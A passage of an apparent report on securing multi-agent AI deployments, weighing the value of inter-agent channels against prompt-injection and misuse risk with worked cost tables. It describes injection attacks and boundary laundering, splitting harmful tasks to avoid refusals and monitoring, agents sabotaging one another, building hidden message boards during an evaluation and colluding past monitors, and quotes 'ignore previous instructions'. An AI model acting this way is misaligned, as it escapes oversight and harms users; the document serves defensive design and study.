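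Experiments by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and by Kim and colleagues show how much removing channels can save and how much the effect on accuracy varies. In the first two rows below, a vote on independent answers replaces a debate. In the other rows, removing the direct links between workers turns a hybrid team into a centralised one.

| Task | Cost saved | Success with the channels | Success without them |
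|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions that every agent sees in full | 29% of tokens | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| Hidden profile, evidence split among five agents | 3% of tokens | 18.2% | 1.0% |
| Financial analysis | 37% of turns | 60.4% | 63.1% |
| Software repairs | 37% of turns | 51.1% | 50.6% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 37% of turns | 34.6% | 28.2% |

The 37 per cent is an average over all of Kim's tasks, and the small differences may be due to chance. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the hybrid team succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time and the centralised team 46.3 per cent. An organisation can therefore often remove many channels with little loss of performance. But the links that were useless in financial analysis seem to have helped in the crafting game, and removing communication severely reduced performance when the evidence was split among agents. An organisation should therefore retest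 a list of removable channels before applying it to a different kind of work.

Channels can also depend on each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the example of three agents that each hold a random 0 or 1 and must work out whether the total is odd. Knowing two of the numbers doesn't help without the third, so if testers opened one channel at a time, each would look worthless until the last one opened. Channels that carry the same information can instead substitute for each other. At the help desk, closing either the direct route to the records agent or the relay through the lookup agent might barely affect the work, because the other can do the job, but closing both would leave the edits to staff. Testers should therefore repeat the measurement after each closure instead of adding up the results of separate tests.

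### Benefits that accuracy scores miss

Speed needs to be measured separately from token use, because agents working in parallel can finish sooner than a chain in which each agent waits for the one before it, even if they use more tokens in total. The measure should be the time from the request to the result, not the sum of the time each agent spends. A help desk might reasonably keep a channel that doesn't improve accuracy if it lets agents correct a customer's record in one minute instead of ten.

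Dividing the work can also keep confidential data apart. In the invented example, the single agent handled 90 per cent of tickets correctly, compared with 88 per cent for the three agents, but it would read outsiders' text, search internal documents and edit records all at once. Separating those powers lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points. The hidden profile experiments suggest that accuracy can fall much further when the answer depends on combining what different agents know.

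Rare cases are easy to miss in a sample. If one ticket in 500 needs a particular channel, a test on 200 random tickets has a 67 per cent chance of including none of them, and the channel will then appear to have no value. The owner of the channel should supply examples of such cases for a separate test. The organisation can then multiply the loss per case from closing the channel by the number of cases a year. If closing it would cost $1,000 per case and 40 cases arise a year, the channel is worth $40,000 a year, even though it is idle most of the time.

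Agents may also need a channel to avoid interfering with each other, and a test that runs one task at a time will not detect this need. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system for running jobs but had no other means of coordinating. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests. In another experiment, researchers told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. The agents sabotaged one another's work, though 98 per cent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce after the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted. Anthropic did not measure how much an agreed channel would have helped in either case. An organisation can measure this by running many tasks at once, with and without the channel, and counting how often the agents interfere with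 each other.

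## Whether closing channels always makes a deployment safer

In the help desk calculations, closing a channel either reduced the expected loss or left it unchanged, partly because marginal risk is calculated with everything else held fixed. In practice, closing a channel may remove information an agent needs to recognise an attack, or lead the organisation to give one agent the permissions of two. If these effects add more expected loss than closing the channel removes, the deployment becomes less safe.

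### The case for isolation

The argument for closing channels is that a closed channel cannot carry an attack, whatever the model does. Filters and better training offer no such guarantee. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, make the same point about tools. An agent with no tool for sending email cannot send email, however capable the model or clever the attack. This works only if ordinary software enforces the limit, because hostile text might override an instruction telling one agent not to contact another.

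*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of agent security organised around isolation. It argues that prompt injection, tool misuse and poisoned memory often share a cause, the loss of separation at some boundary, and that a system should enforce its boundaries through its structure rather than through prompts. Of the five boundaries it describes, four separate an agent from its user, its tools, the execution of its actions and other agents, and the fifth separates the whole system from the outside world.

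One scheme classifies each failure by the boundary that broke first. By this rule, Costello's attack on Now Assist probably began at the boundary with the outside world, when an agent treated a ticket's text as an instruction. The failure then spread through the channel to the records agent. Closing that channel would not have prevented the first mistake, but it would have contained the attack, and containment matters a lot when nobody can reliably prevent such mistakes.

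Jing and colleagues do not recommend removing every link. Under their definition, each interface has a contract limiting how far the receiver trusts a message, what authority the message carries, which capabilities it can use and which stored data it can affect. A message breaks isolation only if it exceeds these limits, and "crossing an interface alone is not unsafe". A channel could therefore count as isolated if it let the lookup agent report a document number but not order an edit.

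The survey contains no experiments of its own, but its argument is sound for any attack that needs the closed channel. The objections concern what else the channel was used for, and what the organisation or the agents do after it is closed.

### Channels that carry corrections

A channel that can carry a false claim can also carry the evidence against it, which is probably why the mesh was the safest topology in the MESA tests. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) expresses the trade-off as two requirements on the number of neighbours each agent has.

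The first requirement is accuracy. Suppose each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, and each answer is independently right 65 per cent of the time. For the vote to be right 90 per cent of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours.

The second is that false claims should die out. If every agent has *k* neighbours, the average number of others that one misled agent misleads at the start is:

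*R* = *q* × *τ* × *k*

*τ* is the average number of times a misled agent exposes each neighbour to the claim before someone corrects it, and *q* is the probability that an exposed neighbour adopts it. The claim tends to die out if *R* is below 1. With *τ* = 0.12 and *q* = 1/3, 16 neighbours give an *R* of 0.64, and any number from 16 to 24 makes the network accurate enough while keeping *R* below 1. With *q* = 2/3, 16 neighbours give an *R* of 1.28, so no network meets both requirements.

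Closing links can therefore make a system less reliable without making it meaningfully safer. But the model probably overstates the value of extra neighbours, because it assumes that agents make independent mistakes, and the mistakes of agents that share a language model are often correlated. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) add in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents tend to conform to one another's errors. The danger of extra links also depends on how many messages the agents send. If each agent divides a fixed number of messages among its neighbours, adding neighbours does not change *R*.

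Niu and colleagues also ran a small test with six agents running Grok 4.3. A planted false claim directly misled 0.67 agents on average when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. The agents had reliability scores for each source and followed them in all 420 decisions. The test therefore confirms the arithmetic but gives little evidence of how agents behave without them.

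### Channels that carry context

An agent may also need context to recognise that a request is harmful. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a malicious user gives a system a harmful task. They compared 13 arrangements, using 100 browser, 160 coding and 44 desktop tasks. The arrangements differed in how they divided the work, which agents could communicate and how much of the earlier activity each agent could see.

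One browser task was to pose as a vendor and email a company to extract details of a project. An agent working alone refused. In a star topology, the orchestrator told one specialist to fill in the address, then the subject, then the message, and told another to click "Send". No agent refused, and the email went out.

The table shows the share of harmful tasks that each arrangement completed with GPT-4o, the main model in the study. Each of the three teams had four specialists, and the star also had an orchestrator.

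| Arrangement | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The number of channels doesn't predict these results well. The mesh, which has the most channels, did best in the browser tasks, while the chain, which has the fewest, did worst in the coding tasks. In the browser tasks, replacing a mesh with a star would close some channels but more than quadruple the harm.

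The results don't support adding agents, though. The single agent, which has no channels, was safest in coding, and its 10 per cent in the browser tasks is too close to the mesh's 7 per cent to tell which was safer. Each desktop figure is based on only two to seven completed tasks, so those differences could easily be due to chance.

Hagag and colleagues suggest that agents refuse more often when they can see the whole request. In the star, each specialist starts with only the orchestrator's latest instruction, while every agent in the mesh can see the goal. With GPT-4o, the mesh refused 78 per cent of the harmful browser tasks at the planning stage and the star refused 45 per cent. The coding chain refused only 8.1 per cent of tasks at that stage, compared with 84.4 per cent for a single agent. The chain ran from design to code to review to test, so a harmful request probably looked like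 an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

This explanation is plausible but does not fit all the results. When every agent in the star could see the full history of actions and reasoning, harmful completion rose slightly in the browser tasks, from 31 to 33 per cent, and from 17.5 to 23.8 per cent in the coding tasks. If seeing more were enough, the rates should have fallen. The history may not have included the user's original words, so the test was inconclusive. In the coding mesh, however, sharing the history lowered the rate from 20.6 to 15 per cent.

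The choice of model mattered at least as much as the arrangement. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of the harmful browser tasks and 1.2 per cent of the coding tasks in any arrangement, but between 6.8 and 15.9 per cent of the desktop tasks. Weaker models completed many more of the harmful browser tasks, and the mesh did not make them safer than a single agent. Qwen3-VL completed 9 per cent of the browser tasks alone, 37 per cent in a star and 20 per cent in a mesh. Llama 70B completed 27, 35 and 36 per cent respectively.

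*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, repeated the browser tasks with newer models and found a similar pattern. Qwen3-235B completed 17 per cent of them alone, 36 per cent in a star and 22 per cent in a mesh, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed no more than 5 per cent in any arrangement. Adding security instructions to the Qwen star's prompts lowered its rate from 36 to 7 per cent. An organisation worried about this kind of misuse would therefore probably gain more from a better model or better instructions than from rearranging its channels.

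Neither study tested prompt injection, which is the main threat in the ServiceNow case. At a help desk, a defence against prompt injection can make fraud harder to detect. Suppose an outsider asks the intake agent to change the bank details on someone else's account. A records agent that receives only "update the bank details on this account" has little reason to refuse. Sending it the original ticket might let it recognise the fraud, but would also expose it to any instructions hidden in the ticket.

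Criminals have already used this weakness. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude to break its work into harmless-looking subtasks and gave these to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the harmful tasks when the group divided them this way. The attackers had built the team themselves, so the case says nothing about which channels a company should close, but it does confirm that dividing a task can hide its purpose outside the laboratory. (Anderson is also an author of both studies of misuse, so the review is not an independent check on them.)

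### When one agent ends up with every permission

After a channel closes, someone still has to do the work it supported. Reid and colleagues describe a human resources agent that processes new employees and has to coordinate with the agents that set up computer access and payroll. If the company closes those links, it can have staff pass the requests along by hand or give the first agent permission to do all three jobs. The second option is cheaper and leaves fewer channels, but anyone who hijacks that agent then also controls computer access and payroll.

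In the invented help desk example, the expected loss from a hijacked records agent was $12,400 a year with three agents and both routes open. If the organisation instead merged the three agents into one, and an attacker hijacked it with the same probability as the intake agent, 0.10 a year, the attacker would no longer have to get instructions past a second agent. The expected loss would then be 0.10 × $500,000 = $50,000 a year, about four times as much, even though the merged system has no channels between agents.

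Cheng and Tsao of the security company Trend Micro measured the benefit of splitting an agent in two. They took 22,899 distinct attacks that had worked on older models in a Microsoft challenge and tried them on an email assistant running GPT-5-mini. The assistant could both read and send email, and 649 of the attacks made it send a message it should not have. The researchers then split the work between one agent that read the email and wrote a summary, and another that could send messages but saw only the summary.

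| Version | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent | 649 |
| One agent, with a structured summary | 92 |
| Two agents | 2 |
| Two agents, with a structured summary | 0 |

The channel between the two agents stayed open, and in the last version 63.7 per cent of the summaries still contained some of the injected content. The attacks failed anyway, probably because the summaries left out the wording that made the instructions persuasive.

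The improvement is large, but the comparison favours the split. The researchers kept only attacks that had already succeeded against the single agent, so its attack success rate is 100 per cent by definition, and some of those attacks might have failed on a second try. They also did not test attacks written to survive the summary. Such attacks might resemble Triedman and colleagues' false error reports, which one agent passed on to another as an ordinary problem.

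Other defences work similarly. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged agent chooses the actions and a quarantined agent handles untrusted material and answers the privileged agent's queries. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) let the agent that reads untrusted material send only short hints to the agent that acts. They report that this prevented prompt injection while preserving most of the system's usefulness. Both designs require the agents to communicate. An organisation that closed the link between them would have to have a person relay the information or let the acting agent read the untrusted material itself.

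Splitting an agent greatly reduced attacks in Cheng and Tsao's experiment, but splitting the browser agent into two specialists and an orchestrator raised harmful completion from 10 to 38 per cent with GPT-4o. The results probably differ because the attackers were different. Splitting helps against someone who plants text in an email, because it keeps that text away from the agent that can act. But when the user is the attacker, splitting can hide the purpose of the request from the agent that might have refused it. A help desk open to the public faces both kinds of attacker, so it should test any split against both.

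### Agents that make their own channels

Closing the listed channels does not isolate agents that can still communicate through a shared resource, as Anthropic's price-fixing agents did through a listings board. Anderson's review describes two cases where agents created such channels without anyone planning it.

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers explained how their agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents had broken into an internal package manager, a system that distributes software, and used file names inside it as a hidden message board. They used the board to share methods of attack, and at least one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI cleared the board without realizing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute found that separate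 instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across test runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

The OpenAI case was unusual because OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models with weaker refusals on hacking tasks. Anderson thinks the agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Both cases show that two agents may be able to communicate even when the inventory lists no channel between them, but neither shows that closing an approved channel drives agents to create a hidden one.

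Hidden coordination is also hard to catch by checking one action at a time. In the *ORBIT* coding tests by Hagag and colleagues, a monitor that reviewed each action separately cut the success rate of a single compromised agent from 72 to 12 per cent but left the rate for two colluding agents at 30 per cent. Some colluding agents left notes for each other in the project's documentation and code comments, and each step could look harmless by itself.

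An organisation that closes a message channel between two agents but leaves them a shared folder may have removed the route that was easier to monitor.

### Useful channels and useful systems

Two of the findings seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things. The MESA tests measured the damage an attacker caused by corrupting a channel, which tended to be greatest for the channels that the work relied on most. The misuse tests measured how easily a malicious user could exploit a system, which the system's performance on ordinary tasks did not predict.

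| | Li and colleagues | Hagag and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who replaces the messages on a channel with false ones | A user who asks for something harmful |
| What they compared | Channels within one system | Whole systems with different arrangements |
| Successful attack | A task the system normally gets right goes wrong | The system completes the harmful task |
| Measure of usefulness | Accuracy lost when the channel closes or its messages are blank | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |

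The MESA result follows partly from the definition of success. False messages on a channel can often turn a right answer into a wrong one if the work depends on that channel, but cannot if the work doesn't use it. Misuse depends on whether an agent refuses, and ordinary tasks never require a refusal, so there is no particular reason to expect accuracy on those tasks to predict misuse.

The published GPT-4o figures for all 13 arrangements suggest that high accuracy can even be a bad sign. In the browser tasks, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and harmful completion is about 0.55, so the more capable arrangements tended to be easier to misuse. In the coding tasks, it is about −0.16, which is close to no relationship. Thirteen related arrangements are too few to establish a pattern, but an organisation that took high accuracy as a sign of safety would have chosen badly in the browser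 tasks, where two specialists under an orchestrator handled 95 per cent of ordinary tasks correctly and completed more harmful tasks than any other arrangement.

Measuring a channel's value therefore cannot replace testing for misuse. If the help desk's direct channel improves accuracy by 4 percentage points, a false message on it could probably cause wrong edits, but the improvement does not show whether the records agent would refuse a fraudulent request from the intake agent. To find out, the organisation has to send harmful requests through the whole system with the channel open and again with it closed, and the closed version may do worse.

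## Choosing which channels to close, narrow or guard

Many useful channels are dangerous, and closing one can make a deployment less safe, so an organisation needs options between open and closed. A safeguard can lower a channel's exposure by making it harder for an attacker to get hostile content to the sender. It can lower *transmission*, the probability that hostile content passes over the channel and takes effect. It can also lower the damage that follows. In the earlier help desk calculation, exposure was the 0.10 chance of a hijacked intake agent, transmission was the 0.2 for the direct channel, and damage was the $500,000 loss.

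### Eight options, from strictest to loosest

| Option | What it lowers | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the channel | Transmission, to zero on that channel | Everything the channel contributed | Text takes another route, or one agent ends up with the permissions of two |
| Hide the receiving agent from discovery | Exposure, since fewer agents can find it | Help with tasks that nobody planned for | A sender that already has the address can still call it |
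| Split agents into teams | Transmission between teams | Jobs that cross teams go through staff | One team holds everything an attack needs, or a shared store links the teams |
| Allow one direction only | Transmission in the closed direction | Answers and confirmations | Error messages and shared files carry text back |
| Allow fixed-format messages only | Transmission of instructions | Detail that does not fit the format | False values in the right format |
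| Cut the receiver's permissions | Damage | Tasks that need the missing permissions | The attack uses an action that is still allowed |
| Require human approval | Transmission | Staff time and delay | Tired people approve everything |
| Monitor | Damage, or transmission if the monitor can block | Computing and false alarms | The monitor misses the attack, or staff react too late |

None of these does much about exposure when the job is to read strangers' text, as it is at a public help desk.

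For Now Assist, Costello's article for AppOmni recommends combining two of the options. Each team should contain only the agents that one task needs, so that a hijacked agent cannot recruit a more powerful one. Tools that edit records or send email should run in supervised mode, where a user confirms each action. However, if one system property is set to "true", any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously, including the supervised ones. ServiceNow leaves this property off by default, but an administrator who checked only each tool's settings would not notice if someone had turned it on.

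Permissions need checking each time an agent uses them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical support-ticket system that checks permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker who compromises a scheduling add-on can use account functions that should have required a fresh check, and then reach the agents for billing and refunds.

Approval works only if the approver sees more than the final instruction. The request should also show whose ticket it came from and which agents handled it.

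### Designs that restrict what untrusted text can trigger

Several research groups have tried to keep agents useful while making some attacks impossible. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build a system on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

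| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate agent reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
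| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted text only as sealed values, which a model without tools has processed | Change what is inside the sealed values |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's wording before the agent writes its reply | Influence the step that came before the deletion |

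All six give up some flexibility, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not measure how much. Later experiments do.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a "code, then execute" design. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted material and passes values to the program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from and checks the organisation's policies before each tool call. A hostile email can alter the text of a summary but cannot add a step to the program. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt injection tests, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks.

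That result was for a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, linked three CaMeL agents and got an attack through:

1. A user asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of the job applicants on Slack.
2. The database agent fetched the applicants' details, which included a planted instruction to email them to an outside address.
3. The orchestrator had the details summarised and pasted the result into its request to the notification agent.
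4. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's words. Its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the details out.

Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the untrusted text became a trusted instruction when it crossed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data and agents can put what they learn into later requests. Allowing requests in only one direction does not prevent it, because an agent can ask a second agent a question and then include untrusted text from the answer in its next request to that agent.

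The multi-CaMeL defence splits each request into an instruction, which the receiver's privileged model reads, and a set of named values, which that model cannot read. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with 949 attacks on each of five models, an average of 12.9 per cent succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL.

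Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss of completed tasks modest for the strongest models, which seems generous. GPT-5.5 completed 86.6 per cent of ordinary tasks without CaMeL, 73.2 per cent with it in each agent and 66.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. It resisted every attack in the test without this protection, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded. An organisation using multi-CaMeL would therefore give up about a fifth of its tasks for no benefit measurable in this test. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost only 8 points, from 87.5 to 79.5 per cent, while Claude Fable 5 lost about 20, from 88.4 to 67.9.

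Most of the failures occurred because a CaMeL agent writes its whole program before seeing the data. If a search result shows that the job needs another step, an ordinary agent can add one, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps already in its program. Sometimes an agent could not find the requested data and returned data for a nearby date or machine instead, and the program continued as normal.

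#### Messages in a fixed format

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* tests a simpler restriction, in which the agent that reads untrusted text may send the acting agent only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. In a shopping test, each customer review became two scores from 0 to 10, for its support of the product and its relevance. In a scheduling test, an email became a list of time slots. Performance did not drop in either test. In a third test, a bug report became a category, some file numbers and some line numbers, and the share of bugs fixed fell from 68.3 to 45.0 per cent, because the wording of a report often helps to explain the fault.

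A fixed plan or a short list of values works poorly when an agent negotiates with another company's agent, because each step depends on the last reply. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters for such conversations. In the first, a language model converts each incoming message into fields such as room type and price per night. An ordinary program then removes every field or value that the format does not allow and replaces names with labels, so a hotel named "ignore previous instructions" would reach the assistant as "hotel_3". The second filter makes the user's own data vaguer before the assistant sees it, for example by turning a home address into a region. Across travel, property and insurance tasks, the two filters together cut the success rate of manipulation attacks on GPT-5 from 60 to 3 per cent, and that of attempts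 to extract private data from 85 to 10 per cent.

| Design and work | Model | Ordinary work done, without and with the design | Attacks that succeed, without and with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed values, shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Typed values, scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Typed values, bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |
| Message and data filters, travel | GPT-5 | 95.4%, 97.0% | 55.3%, 3.3% |
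| Multi-CaMeL, office and other tasks | GPT-5.5 | 86.6%, 66.0% | 0%, 0% |
| Multi-CaMeL, office and other tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3%, 26.8% | 24.6%, 0% |
| Multi-CaMeL, office and other tasks | GPT-4.1 | 78.4%, 24.7% | 36.1%, 0% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the travel figures for ordinary work come from conversations that included attacks. Part of the small gain may have come from the attacks no longer disrupting the assistant. The pattern still makes sense, since a fixed format does little harm to ordinary work when the receiver needs a few facts, and much more when it needs an explanation.

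At the help desk, the lookup agent could send the records agent a record number, the name of a field and a reason chosen from a list. The new address would go as a sealed value that the records agent can save but not read, so an instruction hidden in the address would have no effect. But a fraudulent change of bank details would still get through, because it has the right format.

#### The Rule of Two

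Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply than any of these designs, but Meta does not report how much it reduces an agent's usefulness. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders. If the job needs all three, a person or another reliable check must approve the agent's actions. An agent can sometimes switch properties during a session, for example by browsing the web and then losing its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

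The rule misses links if an organisation applies it to one agent at a time. The categorising agent in Costello's test had only the first two properties, and the channel to the records agent supplied the third. Counting the properties of all the agents on a delegation pathway together is safer. Both of the help desk's routes to the records agent then have all three properties and would need approval.

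### Weighing a channel's value against its risk

An organisation that can estimate the amounts involved can be more selective. It should keep a channel if the value the channel adds is greater than its marginal risk plus the cost of any safeguards. Value and risk both depend on which other channels are open, so the reliable way to apply this rule is to compare whole arrangements and choose the one with the highest net value:

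net value = value of the work − expected loss − cost of safeguards

In the help desk example, again with invented yearly amounts, the relay through the lookup agent is worth $20,000. It needs both of its channels, so keeping or closing them is a single decision. The direct channel saves $8,000 in staff time, as in the earlier test, but its wrong edits cost $2,000 to fix, so it is worth $6,000 if the relay is open. Without the relay, the direct channel would do some of the relay's work and be worth $14,000. Having a person approve requests on the direct channel costs $1,000 and cuts the channel's transmission from 0.2 to 0.02.

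| What is open | Value | Expected loss | Safeguards | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither route | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Relay only | $20,000 | $3,000 | $0 | $17,000 |
| Direct channel only | $14,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Direct channel only, with approval | $14,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| Both | $26,000 | $12,400 | $0 | $13,600 |
| Both, with approval on the direct channel | $26,000 | $3,940 | $1,000 | $21,060 |

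The relay is worth keeping. Opening the direct channel without approval would gain $6,000 but add $9,400 of risk, so it should not be opened that way. Requiring approval costs $1,000 and reduces the added risk to $940, which leaves a net gain of $4,060. The best choice is to keep both routes and have someone approve the direct channel's requests.

This result holds even if approvers are less effective than assumed. The direct channel pays for itself as long as its transmission stays below about 0.106, so approvers have to stop only about half of the hostile requests that would otherwise succeed. The $1,000 figure is more doubtful. At $40 an hour, it buys 25 hours, or 3,000 approvals of 30 seconds each. If all 20,000 tickets a year needed approval, each would get 4.5 seconds, too little to read it. So the help desk should require approval only for edits that could do serious harm, such as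 changes to payment details or access rights.

A bigger problem is that the two routes may fail together. Approval on the direct channel then gives no protection, because the attacker can use the other route. In that case, the records agent's risky edits should require approval whichever route the request took.

### When a hijack costs ten times as much

In a hospital, a hijacked records agent might alter a prescription or an allergy record, and the loss could be $5 million instead of $500,000. Suppose everything else stays the same. The hospital also considers allowing only fixed-format messages from the lookup agent to the records agent. This would cut that channel's transmission from 0.2 to 0.02, and it would cost $4,000 a year to maintain the format and handle corrections that don't fit it.

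| What is open | Value | Expected loss | Safeguards | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay only | $20,000 | $30,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| Direct channel only | $14,000 | $100,000 | $0 | −$86,000 |
| Direct channel only, with approval | $14,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Both, with approval on the direct channel | $26,000 | $39,400 | $1,000 | −$14,400 |
| Relay only, fixed format | $20,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $13,000 |
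| Relay in fixed format, and direct channel with approval | $26,000 | $12,940 | $5,000 | $8,060 |

The relay now costs more than it is worth, so the hospital should close it unless it can be narrowed. If the relay closes, the hospital has to reassess the direct channel, which is worth $14,000 by itself but only $6,000 with the relay open. With approval, the direct channel costs $11,000, made up of $10,000 in risk and $1,000 for the approval. The hospital should therefore keep it with approval, though a reviewer who still used the $6,000 value would close it.

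The fixed format is better still, making the relay worth $13,000 after costs. The direct channel should then be closed, because it would add $6,000 of value but bring $9,940 of risk and $1,000 in approval costs. At the ordinary help desk, the fixed format would not be worth buying, because it would cost $4,000 and remove less than $3,000 of expected loss.

These differences are small compared with a $5 million loss, and they rest on rough estimates. A hospital might reasonably keep both routes closed until it has tested the fixed format on its own records.

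### How a risk budget puts a price on risk

Some organisations would rather limit the probability of a disaster than estimate its cost, but the limit still implies a price for that risk. The table leaves out the fixed format and ranks the help desk's other options by the value they add per percentage point of risk, where risk is the yearly probability that a records agent is hijacked.

| Step | Value added, after safeguards | Risk added, in percentage points | Value per percentage point |
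|---|---|---|---|
| Open the direct channel with approval | $13,000 | 0.2 | $65,000 |
| Open the relay as well | $12,000 | 0.588 | About $20,400 |
| Stop requiring approval | $1,000 | 1.692 | About $590 |

If a hijack costs $500,000, each percentage point of risk costs $5,000, so the first two steps are worth taking and the last is not. If a hijack costs $5 million, each point costs $50,000, and only the first step is worth taking. Both results match the earlier tables.

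Suppose management limits the risk to 0.5 per cent a year without estimating what a hijack would cost. Only the first step fits within the limit, because the relay alone carries a risk of 0.6 per cent and opening both routes brings the total to 0.788 per cent. Among these options, stopping after the first step maximises net value only if a hijack costs between about $2 million and $6.5 million. A manager who thinks the cost is $500,000 should conclude that the limit is too strict.

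Wang derives the general version for agents that create other agents, maximizing the value of the whole system within one budget for risk and another for computing. The solution gives each budget a *shadow price*, the extra value that a little more of it would allow. An action is worth taking if its value, plus the expected value of any agents it gives authority to, is at least the risk and computing it uses, each multiplied by its shadow price. If each further helper adds less value per unit of risk than the last, an agent should keep adding helpers until the next one would add less value per unit of risk than the shadow price of risk. A smaller risk budget generally raises that shadow price.

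Separate teams can make their own decisions once they know the price. Wang's model can give an exact price because it allows a mixture of choices, such as using a channel for some jobs and not for others. When each channel has to be either open or closed, the price is a range, as in the example. Teams with linked channels still have to decide together, because the relay's value and risk depend on whether the direct channel is open.

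### What governments advise

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend stricter limits than these calculations imply. In their May 2026 guidance, they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether an organisation could do a repetitive task in a less risky way, or stop doing it. A hospital that followed this advice would probably not let agents edit medical records, however favourable the calculations were.

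In its summary of the advice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the centre's parent agency, recommends deploying agents in stages. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the agency's later advice on using agents for cyber defence is to isolate them, strictly control how systems interact and increase autonomy only as confidence grows. The law firm Reed Smith lists further recommendations in the joint guidance, including that agents should not be able to change their own privileges and that several agents should have to agree on a decision. Requiring agreement is a weaker safeguard if the agents share a model.

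Singapore's approach is closer to the decision rule. The government launched IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and it reached version 1.5 in May. According to LatticeFlow AI's summary, *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an organisation should weigh the likelihood and impact of harm against the benefit of each use, and formally accept the risk that remains. The summary also notes that some jobs suit ordinary software better than agents.

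Several of the controls apply directly to channels. Agents should communicate in structured messages instead of free text, and the organisation should limit which agents can read or write shared memory. Agents should need human approval only for irreversible or high-stakes actions. If the approval system fails, the agents' actions should be blocked. Testers should find out how one compromised agent affects the others.

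Another control limits an agent's permissions to those of the person who authorised it. It would not have stopped Costello's attack, because an administrator had started the agents.

Both governments wrote for organisations in general, so neither document sets how much risk a particular hospital or bank may take. Health and finance regulators can set limits that no saving in staff time would justify crossing, and an organisation should apply those limits before it compares net values.

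### Keeping the decision up to date

A decision about a channel is valid only for the system that the organisation tested. LatticeFlow AI's summary lists changes that should prompt a review: a new model, a modified tool, a new kind of work, falling performance or new regulation. Small changes to a prompt need only a light review, while critical ones need a new risk assessment immediately. For channels, the routine could be:

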